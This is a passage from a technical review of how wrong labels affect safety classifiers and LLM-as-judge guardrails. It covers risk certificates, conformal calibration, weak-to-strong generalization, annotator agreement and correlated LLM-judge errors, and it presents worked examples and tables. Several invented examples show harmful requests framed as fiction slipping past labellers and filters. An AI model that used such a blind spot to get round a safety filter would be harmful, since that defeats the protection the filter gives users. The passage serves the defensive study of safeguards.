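With a bound of 16.9% on overall error, a classifier could still wrongly pass up to 16.9% of all items. It could therefore miss up to 34% of the items labelled "harmful" if they make up half of the total, and all of them if they make up only a sixth.

The same PAC-Bayes method could certify missed harm separately by using only the examples labelled harmful, but the smaller sample would raise the penalty. Suppose half of Egida's 792 examples are harmful and a classifier with a 91-bit description misses none of them. Its certificate for missed harm would be 16%, whereas a classifier with a description of the same length that made no errors on any of the 792 would have an 8% certificate for overall error. Lamb and colleagues do not report separate certificates for missed harm.

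Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, bound missed harm directly. They turn a general-purpose LLM into a safety classifier through its system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts from training data. It then uses held-out examples labelled harmful to calculate the binomial bound on each candidate's missed-harm rate, with a stricter confidence level to account for testing 20 candidates. Among the candidates whose bound is below a chosen limit, it picks the one that passes the most acceptable items.

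One test uses privacy violations from BeaverTails, with a limit of 30% at 90% confidence. The original prompt passed every acceptable response in the test set but missed 52% of the violations. The prompt that the method chose missed 15% and passed 97% of acceptable responses. If one response in ten were a violation, the overall error would be 5.2% for the original prompt and 4.2% for the chosen one, a difference of only one percentage point despite the large difference in missed violations. Prompts optimised for average performance by three standard methods missed only 12% or 13% of violations on the same test, so the certified method's advantage was its guarantee rather than a lower rate of missed violations.

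Certifying a low miss rate requires many harmful examples. With 20 candidate prompts and 90% confidence, a prompt that catches every held-out harmful example needs at least 51 of them to certify a miss rate below 10%, and 528 to certify one below 1%. In four of 12 tests on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), none of the 20 candidates met the limit on the miss rate. A second method, which rewrites prompts using restricted feedback from the held-out data, found a certifiable prompt in all 12.

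These bounds still depend on the labels. If labellers marked a privacy violation as acceptable, a prompt that lets it through is scored as correct on that example, which makes the method more likely to choose that prompt.

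## Experiments on training and calibrating with wrong labels

The true risk behind a given certificate depends on s, the share of wrong labels that the classifier repeats on new items. Researchers can study this by corrupting labels they trust, training on the corrupted labels and testing against the original ones. In most of these experiments, random flips did much less damage than the same number of patterned errors.

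### Random flips and patterned errors at equal rates

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question, then picks one of the listed answers. Its tasks include routing support tickets and rating urgency. An LLM wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. The same LLM then answered each question again without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped examples where the two answers differed.

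Khan and Misri corrupted the training labels in two ways. Random flips replaced the right answer with any other option, while confusable flips replaced it with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels ranked highest. The table shows accuracy on 1,065 test examples with uncorrupted labels, for Laya and for a simple classifier based on word and character counts.

| Training labels changed | Laya | Simple classifier |
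|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% |

At the 20% rate, confusable flips lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points and random flips lowered it by 3.4. Khan and Misri estimate that the full training set with 20% random flips was as useful as about 1,098 clean examples, while the set with confusable flips was as useful as only 455. The first figure is 39% of the set, close to the factor (1 − 2η)² = 36% from the theory of uniform noise with two labels, though many of these questions have more than two options.

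The gap between the two kinds of flip may be smaller than it looks. Each result with corrupted labels comes from a single training run. The team also used the test examples to identify confusable options, which could make flips between those options unusually harmful on this test. The test examples come from the same LLM as the training examples.

Real LLM errors seem to be of the confusable kind more often than chance would predict. A second LLM from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions (48%), it chose the confusable option, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 27%. By interpolation, Khan and Misri estimate that 3.5% wrong labels cause a loss of 1.3 points if all the errors are confusable and 0.1 if they are random.

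Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested much higher error rates in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They trained BERT, a small language model, on SemEval, where the task is to choose which of nine options describes the relationship between two words in a sentence.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy of the labels | BERT's accuracy |
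|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 50% | 65.1% |
| Flips that depend on the text | 50% | 59.8% |
| Flips to a similar class | 50% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.5% | 51.6% |

Random flips spread the wrong labels over eight classes, so the right class remains eight times as common as any wrong one. Flips to a similar class put all the wrong labels on one class, which then appears as often as the right one. BERT did 13.5 points worse when trained on Llama's labels than on the randomly flipped ones, although Llama's were almost as accurate.

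These results don't carry over directly to a classifier with two labels. Each item then has only one possible wrong label, so patterned errors can differ from random ones only in which items they affect.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, ran that comparison on PatchCamelyon, a set of images of tissue with and without cancer. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, labelled 50,000 images and got 27.2% wrong. The team also flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random to make a second set of labels. They scored the trained classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random cancer image gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Classifiers trained with random flips scored 0.938 to 0.958, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.841 to 0.854, close to BiomedCLIP's own score of about 0.84.

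On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, the order reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels worked better than labels with 28.3% flipped at random, by 0.027 to 0.044 AUC. This was despite BiomedCLIP judging only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, with the team copying that judgement to every label. Most of the findings are rare, and for a rare finding, random flips create far more false positives than there are true cases. If 1% of images show a finding, only about 2.5% of the labels that say "present" are right after the flips. The same would happen with a rare type of harm. The comparison is not fully matched, because 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate for judging abnormality, and its copied labels have other error rates for individual findings.

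Medical images and support tickets are poor substitutes for safety data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a closer match, a benchmark for classifiers that check whether a response agrees with its source text. The benchmark includes labels from an LLM judge, two sets that imitate human annotators' mistakes, and one with random flips. The judge is wrong on 25.1% of items, compared with 15% in the simulated sets. Anyone comparing the judge's labels with the simulated ones therefore has to separate the effect of the error pattern from the effect of the higher error rate.

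### When a model's labels stop helping

A developer with a few carefully checked labels and many model-generated ones has to decide whether to combine them. Xu and colleagues tested combining them by training on different mixtures of the two. The table gives AUC on the tissue images.

| Checked labels | Checked labels only | With 1,000 model labels | With 50,000 model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
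| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.874 |

On photographs of skin lesions, BiomedCLIP's labels helped a great deal when there were only ten checked labels but lowered the score once there were 100, with the crossover between 20 and 50. On chest X-rays, the crossover came between 250 and 500 checked labels overall, and between 250 and more than 5,000 for individual findings. For the label "No Finding", BiomedCLIP's labels did harm even with 50 checked labels, the smallest number tested, because a high abnormality score means the opposite of that label. An average over categories can therefore hide a category that the extra labels make worse.

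Xu and colleagues explain the crossover with a simple model. With n checked labels, the error above the lowest achievable level falls as a · n^(−b). With unlimited labels from a model that errs systematically, the error levels off at a distance f above that same level. The two are equal at

n* = (a / f)^(1/b).

Better labellers raise the crossover substantially. On the tissue images, 1 minus the AUC fell from 0.132 with 100 checked labels to 0.030 with 5,000. If the lowest achievable error is near zero, this corresponds to a b of about 0.4, and halving f would raise the crossover about sixfold.

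The losses past the crossover are partly due to how the team combined the data. Every label had the same weight, so 100 checked labels had almost no influence next to 50,000 from BiomedCLIP. A developer could give BiomedCLIP's labels less weight and choose that weight using checked validation data. Keeping only BiomedCLIP's high-confidence labels raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6% and recovered 0.01 to 0.03 AUC when there were at least 50 checked labels. Two training methods designed for noisy labels also reduced the loss on the skin images, but training on the checked labels alone still did better.

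The team suggests a rule for deciding whether to add the model's labels without running a full set of experiments. The rule compares two classifiers on checked validation data, one trained on the checked labels and the other almost entirely on the model's labels, and adds the model's labels only if the second classifier scores higher. On the skin and X-ray images, it correctly predicted whether adding them would help or hurt in 39 of 42 cases. The test was lenient, since the scores it compared came from the same training runs whose results it predicted.

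### When a student corrects its teacher

A classifier trained on a model's labels can end up more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made this well known in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training large language models on labels from much smaller ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance when an extra training term rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. The gains were much smaller for reward models, which predict which response people prefer. Larger models also repeated fewer errors from the model that supplied their labels than smaller ones did, although all were trained to imitate it.

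The main idea of *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) is that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional ones. Whether it can do so depends on which items it treats alike. Two items are neighbours if they are close variants, such as paraphrases. In the simplest case, the student always gives neighbours the same verdict.

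Consider only truly harmful items, and suppose that the teacher labels a share α of them "acceptable". The argument has four steps:

1. Among the harmful items that the teacher labelled correctly, let p be the share that the student flags.
2. The expansion condition, with a constant c, requires that these flagged items have neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and that those neighbours make up at least a share c · p of all the mislabelled items. It must hold for every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled items, since nobody knows in advance which ones the student will flag.
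3. Neighbours get the same verdict, so the student also flags at least c · p of the mislabelled items. It therefore repeats at most 1 − c · p of the teacher's errors.
4. Let d be the share of harmful items on which the student disagrees with the teacher's label. The identity R = R′ − η + 2sη, applied to harmful items only, then gives

missed-harm rate ≤ d + α · (1 − 2 · c · p).

If c is zero, this is the additive bound again. If α is 20%, c is 0.9 and p is 95%, the student repeats at most 14.5% of the wrong labels and misses at most 6.9% of harmful items, while the teacher misses 20%. The full theorem also allows the student to treat some neighbours differently, which makes the bound looser.

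In a small example, five harmful requests ask how to build a weapon and five ask how to steal a car, and all ten are equally common. The teacher looks for keywords and misses one request in each group because the keyword is misspelled. The student recognises the five requests in a group as near-duplicates and gives them all the same verdict. It disagrees with four of the teacher's labels if it passes a group, but with only one if it flags the group. The student that fits the labels best therefore flags all ten requests and corrects both of the teacher's errors.

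Now suppose the two mislabelled requests are set in fiction, and the student treats fictional requests as similar to each other but unlike the other eight. No correctly labelled request has a mislabelled neighbour, so c is zero. The student can pass both fictional requests and agree with every label, repeating all of the teacher's errors.

Giving neighbouring requests the same label can also make the student less accurate than the teacher. If the teacher missed three of the five requests in each group, the student would match more of the teacher's labels by passing the whole group. It would then miss all ten requests, four more than the teacher.

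Lang and colleagues show that a developer can check the expansion condition on a finite sample, and they report evidence that it holds in practice. The condition doesn't require the student to be larger than the teacher, so the experiments of Ye and colleagues are also relevant. Besides plain BERT, they tested a method that uses neighbours directly. It sets aside training examples with suspicious-looking labels, looks up the labels of the nearest remaining examples, and trains a second model to recover the right label from these candidates. The table gives test accuracy when Llama 3 70B supplied the labels.

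| Task | Number of classes | Llama 3 70B | BERT | BERT with neighbours' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in financial text | 2 | 89.9% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Types of question | 6 | 81.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Relationships between words | 9 | 47.5% | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| News topics | 20 | 74.0% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

Plain BERT scored within about 4 points of its teacher, Llama, on every task. Using the neighbours' labels raised BERT's score each time, most of all where Llama made the most errors. This suggests that many mislabelled texts had correctly labelled neighbours. On news topics, BERT remained less accurate than Llama even with this improvement.

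A student can be about as accurate as its teacher without making the same errors. On the financial claims, Llama was wrong on 10.1% of items and BERT on 9.5%, so BERT could have repeated anywhere from none to 94% of Llama's errors. To measure s, a study has to report how often the student and teacher are wrong on the same items, as Burns and colleagues did.

Xu and colleagues found that using a larger student made little difference. They trained six image classifiers, with 8 to 89 million parameters, on BiomedCLIP's labels and at most 50 checked ones. Each classifier's best AUC was between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. This seems to conflict with the results on larger language models. One possible reason is that five of the six classifiers had learned their features from everyday photographs, and those features may not place a mislabelled tissue image near a correctly labelled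 one with the same diagnosis.

A safety classifier built on the same language model as its labeller may share the labeller's failure to recognise harmful requests framed as fiction. Nothing would then lead it to group those requests with the plain versions that the labeller caught.

### Wrong labels in calibration

Label errors also matter after training, when a developer sets the threshold at which a system acts. Conformal risk control sets this threshold using a held-out labelled sample. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each possible threshold, then picks the least restrictive threshold whose bound stays below a chosen limit. Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee covers errors measured against the recorded labels.

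*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies this method to models that describe images. The system splits a description into claims and prompts the same model to judge whether each one is true. It keeps the claims for which "Yes" has a high enough probability and abstains if there are none. The risk is the average share of false claims among those kept, with abstentions counted as zero. The researchers flipped some of the calibration labels at random and measured the risk against the original labels. The results are averages over 20 sets of flips for LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing.

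| Calibration labels flipped | Threshold | Risk on test images | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random flips made the system more cautious because most claims with a high score are true, so a flip usually makes a true claim look false. The limit on risk was 10%. With 400 images and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality takes up 5.4 points of that, so the measured risk on the calibration set can be at most 4.6%. When 15% of the labels are flipped, about 15% of true claims look false. Even a system that kept only true claims could then answer for no more than about 31% of images before exceeding 4.6%. (The formal guarantee for these settings is 17%, since the method tries many thresholds.)

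Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic bias in the labels could instead make the threshold too permissive. This is a serious concern for a safety filter, because labellers who miss harms make it look safer than it is. The next table gives an invented example with 10,000 calibration items, of which 570 are harmful. A classifier has sorted the items by how risky they look, and the developer wants at most 1% of the passed items to be harmful. In the third column of counts, the labeller has missed 120 harmful requests set in fiction. In the last column, the same share of labels (1.2%) has been flipped at random.

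| Risk score | Items | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful, fiction missed | Labelled harmful, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 20 | 20 | 116 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 150 | 30 | 164 |
| High | 500 | 400 | 400 | 396 |

With correct labels and no allowance for sampling error, the developer would pass only the low-risk group, where 0.25% of items are harmful. Adding the middle group would raise the harmful share to 1.8%. When labels are flipped at random, even the low-risk group appears to be 1.4% harmful, so the filter passes nothing. When the labeller misses the fictional requests, the low and middle groups together appear to be only 0.5% harmful. The filter then passes both groups and misses 30% of all harmful items, up from 3.5% with correct labels.

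Missed harms can loosen a threshold even if they occur at random. Among the items that a filter passes, let r be the share that are truly harmful. Under class-conditional noise, the share labelled harmful is

r · (1 − ρ₊) + (1 − r) · ρ₋.

The filter looks safer than it is whenever r · ρ₊ is greater than (1 − r) · ρ₋, where r is the share of passed items that are harmful, ρ₊ is the labellers' miss rate and ρ₋ is their false-alarm rate. If the two error rates are equal, this can't happen as long as fewer than half of the passed items are harmful, which is why symmetric flips lead to caution. But if labellers miss 30% of harms and raise no false alarms, a filter that appears to meet a 1% limit on r may have an r of 1.4%.

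*IntroConformal* flipped labels symmetrically, so its experiment doesn't cover the errors of the LLMs that supplied its calibration labels. For two of the three tasks, GPT-5.4 judged whether claims were true. A human reviewer agreed with it on 86.0% of 372 claims. The other 14% could tighten or loosen the threshold, depending on how many were false claims that GPT-5.4 accepted and how many were true claims that it rejected.

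Some methods calibrate a separate threshold for each group of items, so that a good average doesn't hide a high error rate in one group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, do this for models that answer multiple-choice questions, grouping the questions by subject and difficulty. They report that their method "degrades gracefully under label noise". Random label errors would probably make the method more cautious, because it bounds each group's error rate using the number of recorded errors, and a randomly wrong label usually turns a correct answer into a recorded error.

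Separate thresholds do not protect a group in which the labeller makes the same mistakes as the model. If a group has 100 answered questions and no recorded errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 4.5% at 99% confidence. The method would accept that group under a 10% limit, even if the model was wrong on 30 of the questions and the labeller made the same 30 mistakes.

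## How often safety labels are wrong, and whether annotators err together

Bounding a classifier's true risk requires the label-error rate η, but teams that build safety data sets more often report annotator agreement. The disagreement rate gives a lower bound on the annotators' average error rate, but high agreement doesn't give an upper bound, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other. A majority vote doesn't remove these shared mistakes, so the value of extra annotators depends on how independently they err.

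### What an agreement rate reveals

Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers for BeaverTails agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a question-and-answer pair was safe, but only 60.9% of the time when ranking answers to the same question by harmlessness. Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74% for Aegis2.0.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. Since 55.4% of BeaverTails labels are "unsafe", two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 50.6% of the time. If 81.7% is the rate for pairs of crowdworkers, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.63, below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got with detailed guidelines.

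If the policy settles every item, one of two annotators who disagree about safety must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, or 9.2% for BeaverTails. For Aegis2.0 it is at least 13%, if the 74% refers to the safe-or-unsafe verdict. To turn this minimum into an estimate, one has to assume a value for r, the correlation between two annotators' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The correlation adds a factor of 1 − r to the earlier formula for two annotators with the same error rate η:

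disagreement rate = 2η(1 − η)(1 − r).

The table gives the error rate of a single annotator that would produce the reported agreement.

| Correlation between errors | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 32% |

The agreement rate is compatible with every row. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers have similar cultural backgrounds, which is one reason to expect the workers' errors to be positively correlated.

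The majority labels in Aegis2.0 should be more accurate than single votes. With exactly three votes per item and 26% disagreement between pairs of annotators, the vote is split on 39% of items. Changing one vote could reverse the label on any of these. If the annotators err independently, the majority is wrong on about 6% of items.

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the text. Ji and colleagues compared how human annotators, GPT-4 and their own classifier labelled answers from four models. The three disagreed more about answers from the two Alpaca models, which often complied with harmful requests, than about those from the two safer models. All the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, so its agreement rate may be a poor guide to agreement on labels for a modern assistant's output.

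### Disagreement without error

These calculations treat every disagreement as a mistake by one of the annotators, which is wrong if the policy doesn't settle the case. During the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, crowdworkers judged safety and ranked the answers in one step. They and the researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15% after the team separated the two tasks and introduced the 14 harm categories.

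The BeaverTails instructions now settle some of these cases. A false account of an election counts as safe because the falsehood doesn't concern safety, law or morality, while telling someone that 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat counts as unsafe. Without such a rule, two annotators could label the election answer differently without either being wrong.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of an LLM's apparent error comes from ambiguity in the task. After fixing a set of reference labels, they have two further people label a sample using the LLM's instructions. If people depart from the reference on a share h of items and the LLM on a share m, the method attributes

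m · h / (h + m)

to the task and the rest to the LLM. With h at 10% and m at 20%, the task accounts for 6.7 points and the LLM for 13.3.

The formula uses only the two rates. If both are 20%, it attributes 10 percentage points to the task, whether the people and the LLM disagreed with the reference on the same items or on entirely different ones. A mistake that people and the LLM both make also adds to the estimate of ambiguity. Xu and colleagues tested the method on four educational tasks with ordered categories, applying the formula separately to near misses and larger errors. For safety labels, asking the policy's owner to rule on a sample of disputed items would be more direct.

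### What a relabelling audit found

The audit by Avinash and colleagues comes closer to measuring error because it compares the original labels with a second, more careful judgement. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts differed from the original labels.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels compared | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Harmful to acceptable | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Acceptable to harmful | 341 | 1,353 |
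| Total disagreement | 20.9% | 20.3% |

For text, 97% of the changes were from "harmful" to "acceptable". This is consistent with keyword labelling, which flags a listed word in any context. If Gemini's verdicts are right, and if the published class counts describe the data after relabelling, the original labels wrongly flagged 36% of acceptable texts and missed 1.6% of harmful ones. A noise formula that assumed a uniform error rate of 20.9% would substantially underestimate the error rate for acceptable texts and overestimate it for harmful ones.

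The paper's described procedure suggests that far fewer image labels changed than the table implies. The team's policy was to keep every "harmful" image label, so Gemini's 2,104 proposals to remove that label should have had no effect. That leaves 1,353 changes, or 8% of the images.

The audit treated Gemini's labels as correct, and the researchers checked samples of the changes it proposed. These checks can catch Gemini's mistakes where it disagreed with the original label, but not where both were wrong in the same way. The 20.9% is therefore the rate at which Gemini and the original labels disagreed. If Gemini was right in 90% of the disagreements over text, the original error rate was 18.8% plus any mistakes they shared. The test sets were also relabelled, so a classifier that learns Gemini's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

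The rate is probably due largely to the crude labels Avinash and colleagues started with. They cite controlled studies in which ignoring the context led to wrong toxicity labels on only about 5% of posts.

### When a vote helps

Collecting several labels for each item is the usual defence against individual mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, give the error rate of a majority vote among an odd number k of independent annotators. If each errs with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability

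Σ C(k, j) · η^j · (1 − η)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j annotators are wrong. With five annotators and an error rate of 10%, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 0.81%. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the error rate of a single annotator.

The result is very different if the errors are related. In the table, five annotators each have a 10% error rate throughout, and only the pattern of their errors changes.

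| Pattern of errors | Agreement between pairs | Correlation r | Effective votes | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 0 | 5 | 0.9% |
| All share one verdict half the time | 91% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.4% |
| All errors fall on 18% of items | 91% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 10.8% |
| Always together | 100% | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The 5.4% in the second row is the average of 10%, for the half of items where one verdict decides everything, and 0.9% for the other half. The effective number of votes is

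k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of k correlated votes. As k grows, it approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two votes. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand annotators are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Agreement and correlation are the same in the two middle rows, yet the majority errs twice as often in the third row as in the second. The annotators in the third row decide independently, but each has a 55% chance of being wrong on the difficult items, so voting makes errors more likely there and the majority ends up less accurate than a single annotator. The effective number of votes doesn't capture this because it measures only how much the votes repeat the same information.

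The dependent patterns all have higher agreement than the independent one, so a project that selected annotators for agreeing with each other could raise its agreement rate while making its majority labels worse.

Crowdworkers may also consult the same LLM. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used LLMs to cheat on a summarising task. Suppose that each of five annotators has a 40% chance of copying from the same LLM, and that the LLM and the honest annotators each err independently 10% of the time. If three or more copy, the LLM's label wins the vote. Averaged over all possible numbers of copiers, the majority is wrong 4.4% of the time, about five times as often as it would be without copying.

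Wei and colleagues also compare majority voting with keeping each vote as a separate training label. Their bounds give better guarantees for separate labels when error rates are high or annotators are few, because majority voting then does little to reduce error. With three independent annotators who each err 10% of the time, however, majority voting cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and at 95% confidence their formula for ordinary training gives a better guarantee for voting at any sample size. Developers should still store the separate votes, because they are needed to study how annotators' errors are related.

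### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model instead estimates each annotator's error rates, without needing any true labels. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, calculates how often each annotator would be wrong if that guess were right, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Data programming applies the same idea to crude labellers such as keyword rules, and in its basic form treats each one as an annotator.

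Both rely on conditional independence. Among items with the same true label, one annotator's mistake must not make another's more or less likely. With two labels and equal error rates for both classes, we can see how the method gets accuracy from agreement alone. Let s₁₂ be the share of items on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Under conditional independence,

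s₁₂ = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂).

Three annotators give three such equations, from which

(1 − 2η₁)² = s₁₂ · s₁₃ / s₂₃.

Now suppose that two of the three annotators are LLMs. Each errs on 20% of items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The third annotator is a person who errs independently on 10%. The LLMs then agree with each other on 84% of items, and each agrees with the person on 74%.

| Annotator | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
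|---|---|---|
| First LLM | 20% | 8.8% |
| Second LLM | 20% | 8.8% |
| Person | 10% | 20.9% |

The estimates rank the annotators' accuracy in the wrong order because the formula counts the LLMs' shared mistakes as evidence that they are accurate. If harmful and acceptable items are equally common, the model assigns a 97% probability to the LLMs' verdict when both LLMs disagree with the person. The person is right in 60% of those cases. The combined labels are wrong on 13.6% of items, so the developer would have done better to use the person's labels alone.

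These agreement rates fit the model perfectly, so data from three annotators would not reveal the problem. A fourth annotator allows a partial check, because conditional independence requires s₁₂ · s₃₄, s₁₃ · s₂₄ and s₁₄ · s₂₃ to be equal. But the three products are also equal if all four annotators have the same error rate and every pair shares mistakes to the same degree.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the Dawid–Skene method identifies unreliable annotators when some of them copy from an LLM. They took real crowdsourced labels and replaced random groups of workers with simulated cheats, some copying GPT-4 and others answering at random or mostly with the most common label. They measured the probability that the method rated an honest worker above a cheat. This probability averaged 85% for judgements of toxicity and 68% for judgements of which of two LLM responses is better. In the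 worst tenth of trials on the second task, it was 41% or lower, which is worse than guessing. The method did well when few workers copied the LLM, and worse as more did.

### How language models' errors are related

Using several LLMs avoids the problem only if they make different mistakes. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, cite studies that found substantial correlations between the errors of LLM judges. Possible causes include shared training data, similar prompts, and shared preferences for longer responses or whichever response comes first.

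Zhang and colleagues tested a related kind of independence by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models each question three times. The questions came from 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and from 10,461 comparisons of LLM responses. They found that one LLM's answer generally still carries information about another's, or about a person's, once a third LLM answer is known. Conditioning on a second answer from the same model weakened the link between an LLM's labels and people's but didn't remove it.

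This result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it may seem, because the test held another LLM's answer fixed, whereas the Dawid–Skene assumption concerns independence given the true label. Two accurate models would still give related answers in such a test because both tend to match the true label. In the same test, people's labels had more in common with each other than with an LLM's labels when the LLM answer held fixed came from the same model. People's judgements therefore share something that the LLM's lack, but the data can't show whether it is better judgement or a common bias.

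Errors can also cluster on certain kinds of input, as in the third row of the voting table. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, had GPT-3.5 sort research papers by field and compared its labels with the true ones. It labelled 64.7% of database papers correctly overall, but when the team grouped similar papers, accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of database papers to 21.6% in another. Anyone who corrected for noise using the 64.7% average would trust labels in the worst cluster far too much. The team found similar gaps in other collections of papers and web pages.

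The model in that study is old, and sorting papers has little to do with safety. Hate speech is a closer case. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on 5,000 comments in Bangla, with six possible labels and 21 identity categories. Several large models did especially badly on categories such as politicians and diplomats. GPT-4o Mini had an F1 score of 42.4% for politicians. These models are also well behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to today's error rates, but the uneven accuracy across categories is still a reason to report errors by type of content.

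### Repairs and what they require

One fix is to remove annotators whose labels add nothing to an LLM's. Zhang and colleagues measure how often each annotator agrees with a second annotator on the same question. They then subtract how often the first annotator's answer to one question matches the second's answer to a different question that an LLM labelled the same way. An annotator who copies that LLM gives the same answer to both questions, so the two rates are about equal and the score is near zero.

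On the same simulated cheats, this method rated an honest worker above a cheat 85% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the task. It requires the developer to label at least some questions with an LLM similar to the one the workers copy. It also rewards any agreement among workers that the LLM's labels don't account for, so workers who share a misunderstanding of the policy would score well.

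Thapaliya and colleagues address errors that cluster by input by estimating a separate reliability for each label in each cluster. They have no true labels, so they check how often an LLM gives an item the same label as its neighbours, which are items with similar text or a direct link, such as a citation. In unreliable clusters, the method then requires higher classifier confidence before accepting a prediction, and changes existing labels more readily. It beat the strongest competing method in eight of ten comparisons, and 56.8% of the labels it changed became correct.

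The estimate goes wrong if most labels in a cluster are wrong in the same way. Suppose a cluster consists of harmful requests set in fiction, and an LLM marks 78% of them as acceptable. On average, a wrongly labelled request would share its label with 78% of its neighbours and a correctly labelled one with only 22%, so the method would rate the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones.

Other methods model the shared causes of error. Yang and colleagues describe two that combine a fixed set of verdicts from LLM judges. One separates an item's quality from other factors that influence several judges at once, such as response length. The other, an Ising model, includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so this model needs many more parameters than one with a single error rate per judge. A bias that affects all judges alike produces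 the same pattern of verdicts as a real property of the items, so telling the two apart requires outside information.

Yang and colleagues' method, JABER, also selects the next step for a doubtful label: accept it, ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. After each new verdict, it updates the joint probability that the label is right and that a shared bias is active. In their model, a review supports a right label with probability σ(w + b) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w + b). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), w is the reliability of the review, and b is the effect of the bias, which is zero if no bias is active. With w = 1 and b = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

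| | No shared bias | Bias in favour of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

Suppose that a label has an even chance of being right, that there is a 30% chance of bias, and that 73 of 100 reviews support the label. If a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias are equally likely to produce this result, the correct probability that the label is right is 70%. More reviews with the same rate of support don't change that probability. A method that assumes independent reviews would put it near 100%. A fresh label can provide evidence for one explanation over the other if the bias affects fresh labels and reviews to different degrees.

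JABER's measured gains are modest. In synthetic tests, its expected loss averaged 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracks correctness and bias separately. In a test on factual claims with real LLM calls, it made no labelling errors and its costs were 2.67% lower than the simpler version's. To use it, the developer has to specify how reliable each kind of review is, how common and how strong each bias is, and which visible feature of an item signals it. A developer who hasn't noticed that the reviewers overlook harmful requests set in fiction can't specify any of this for that bias.

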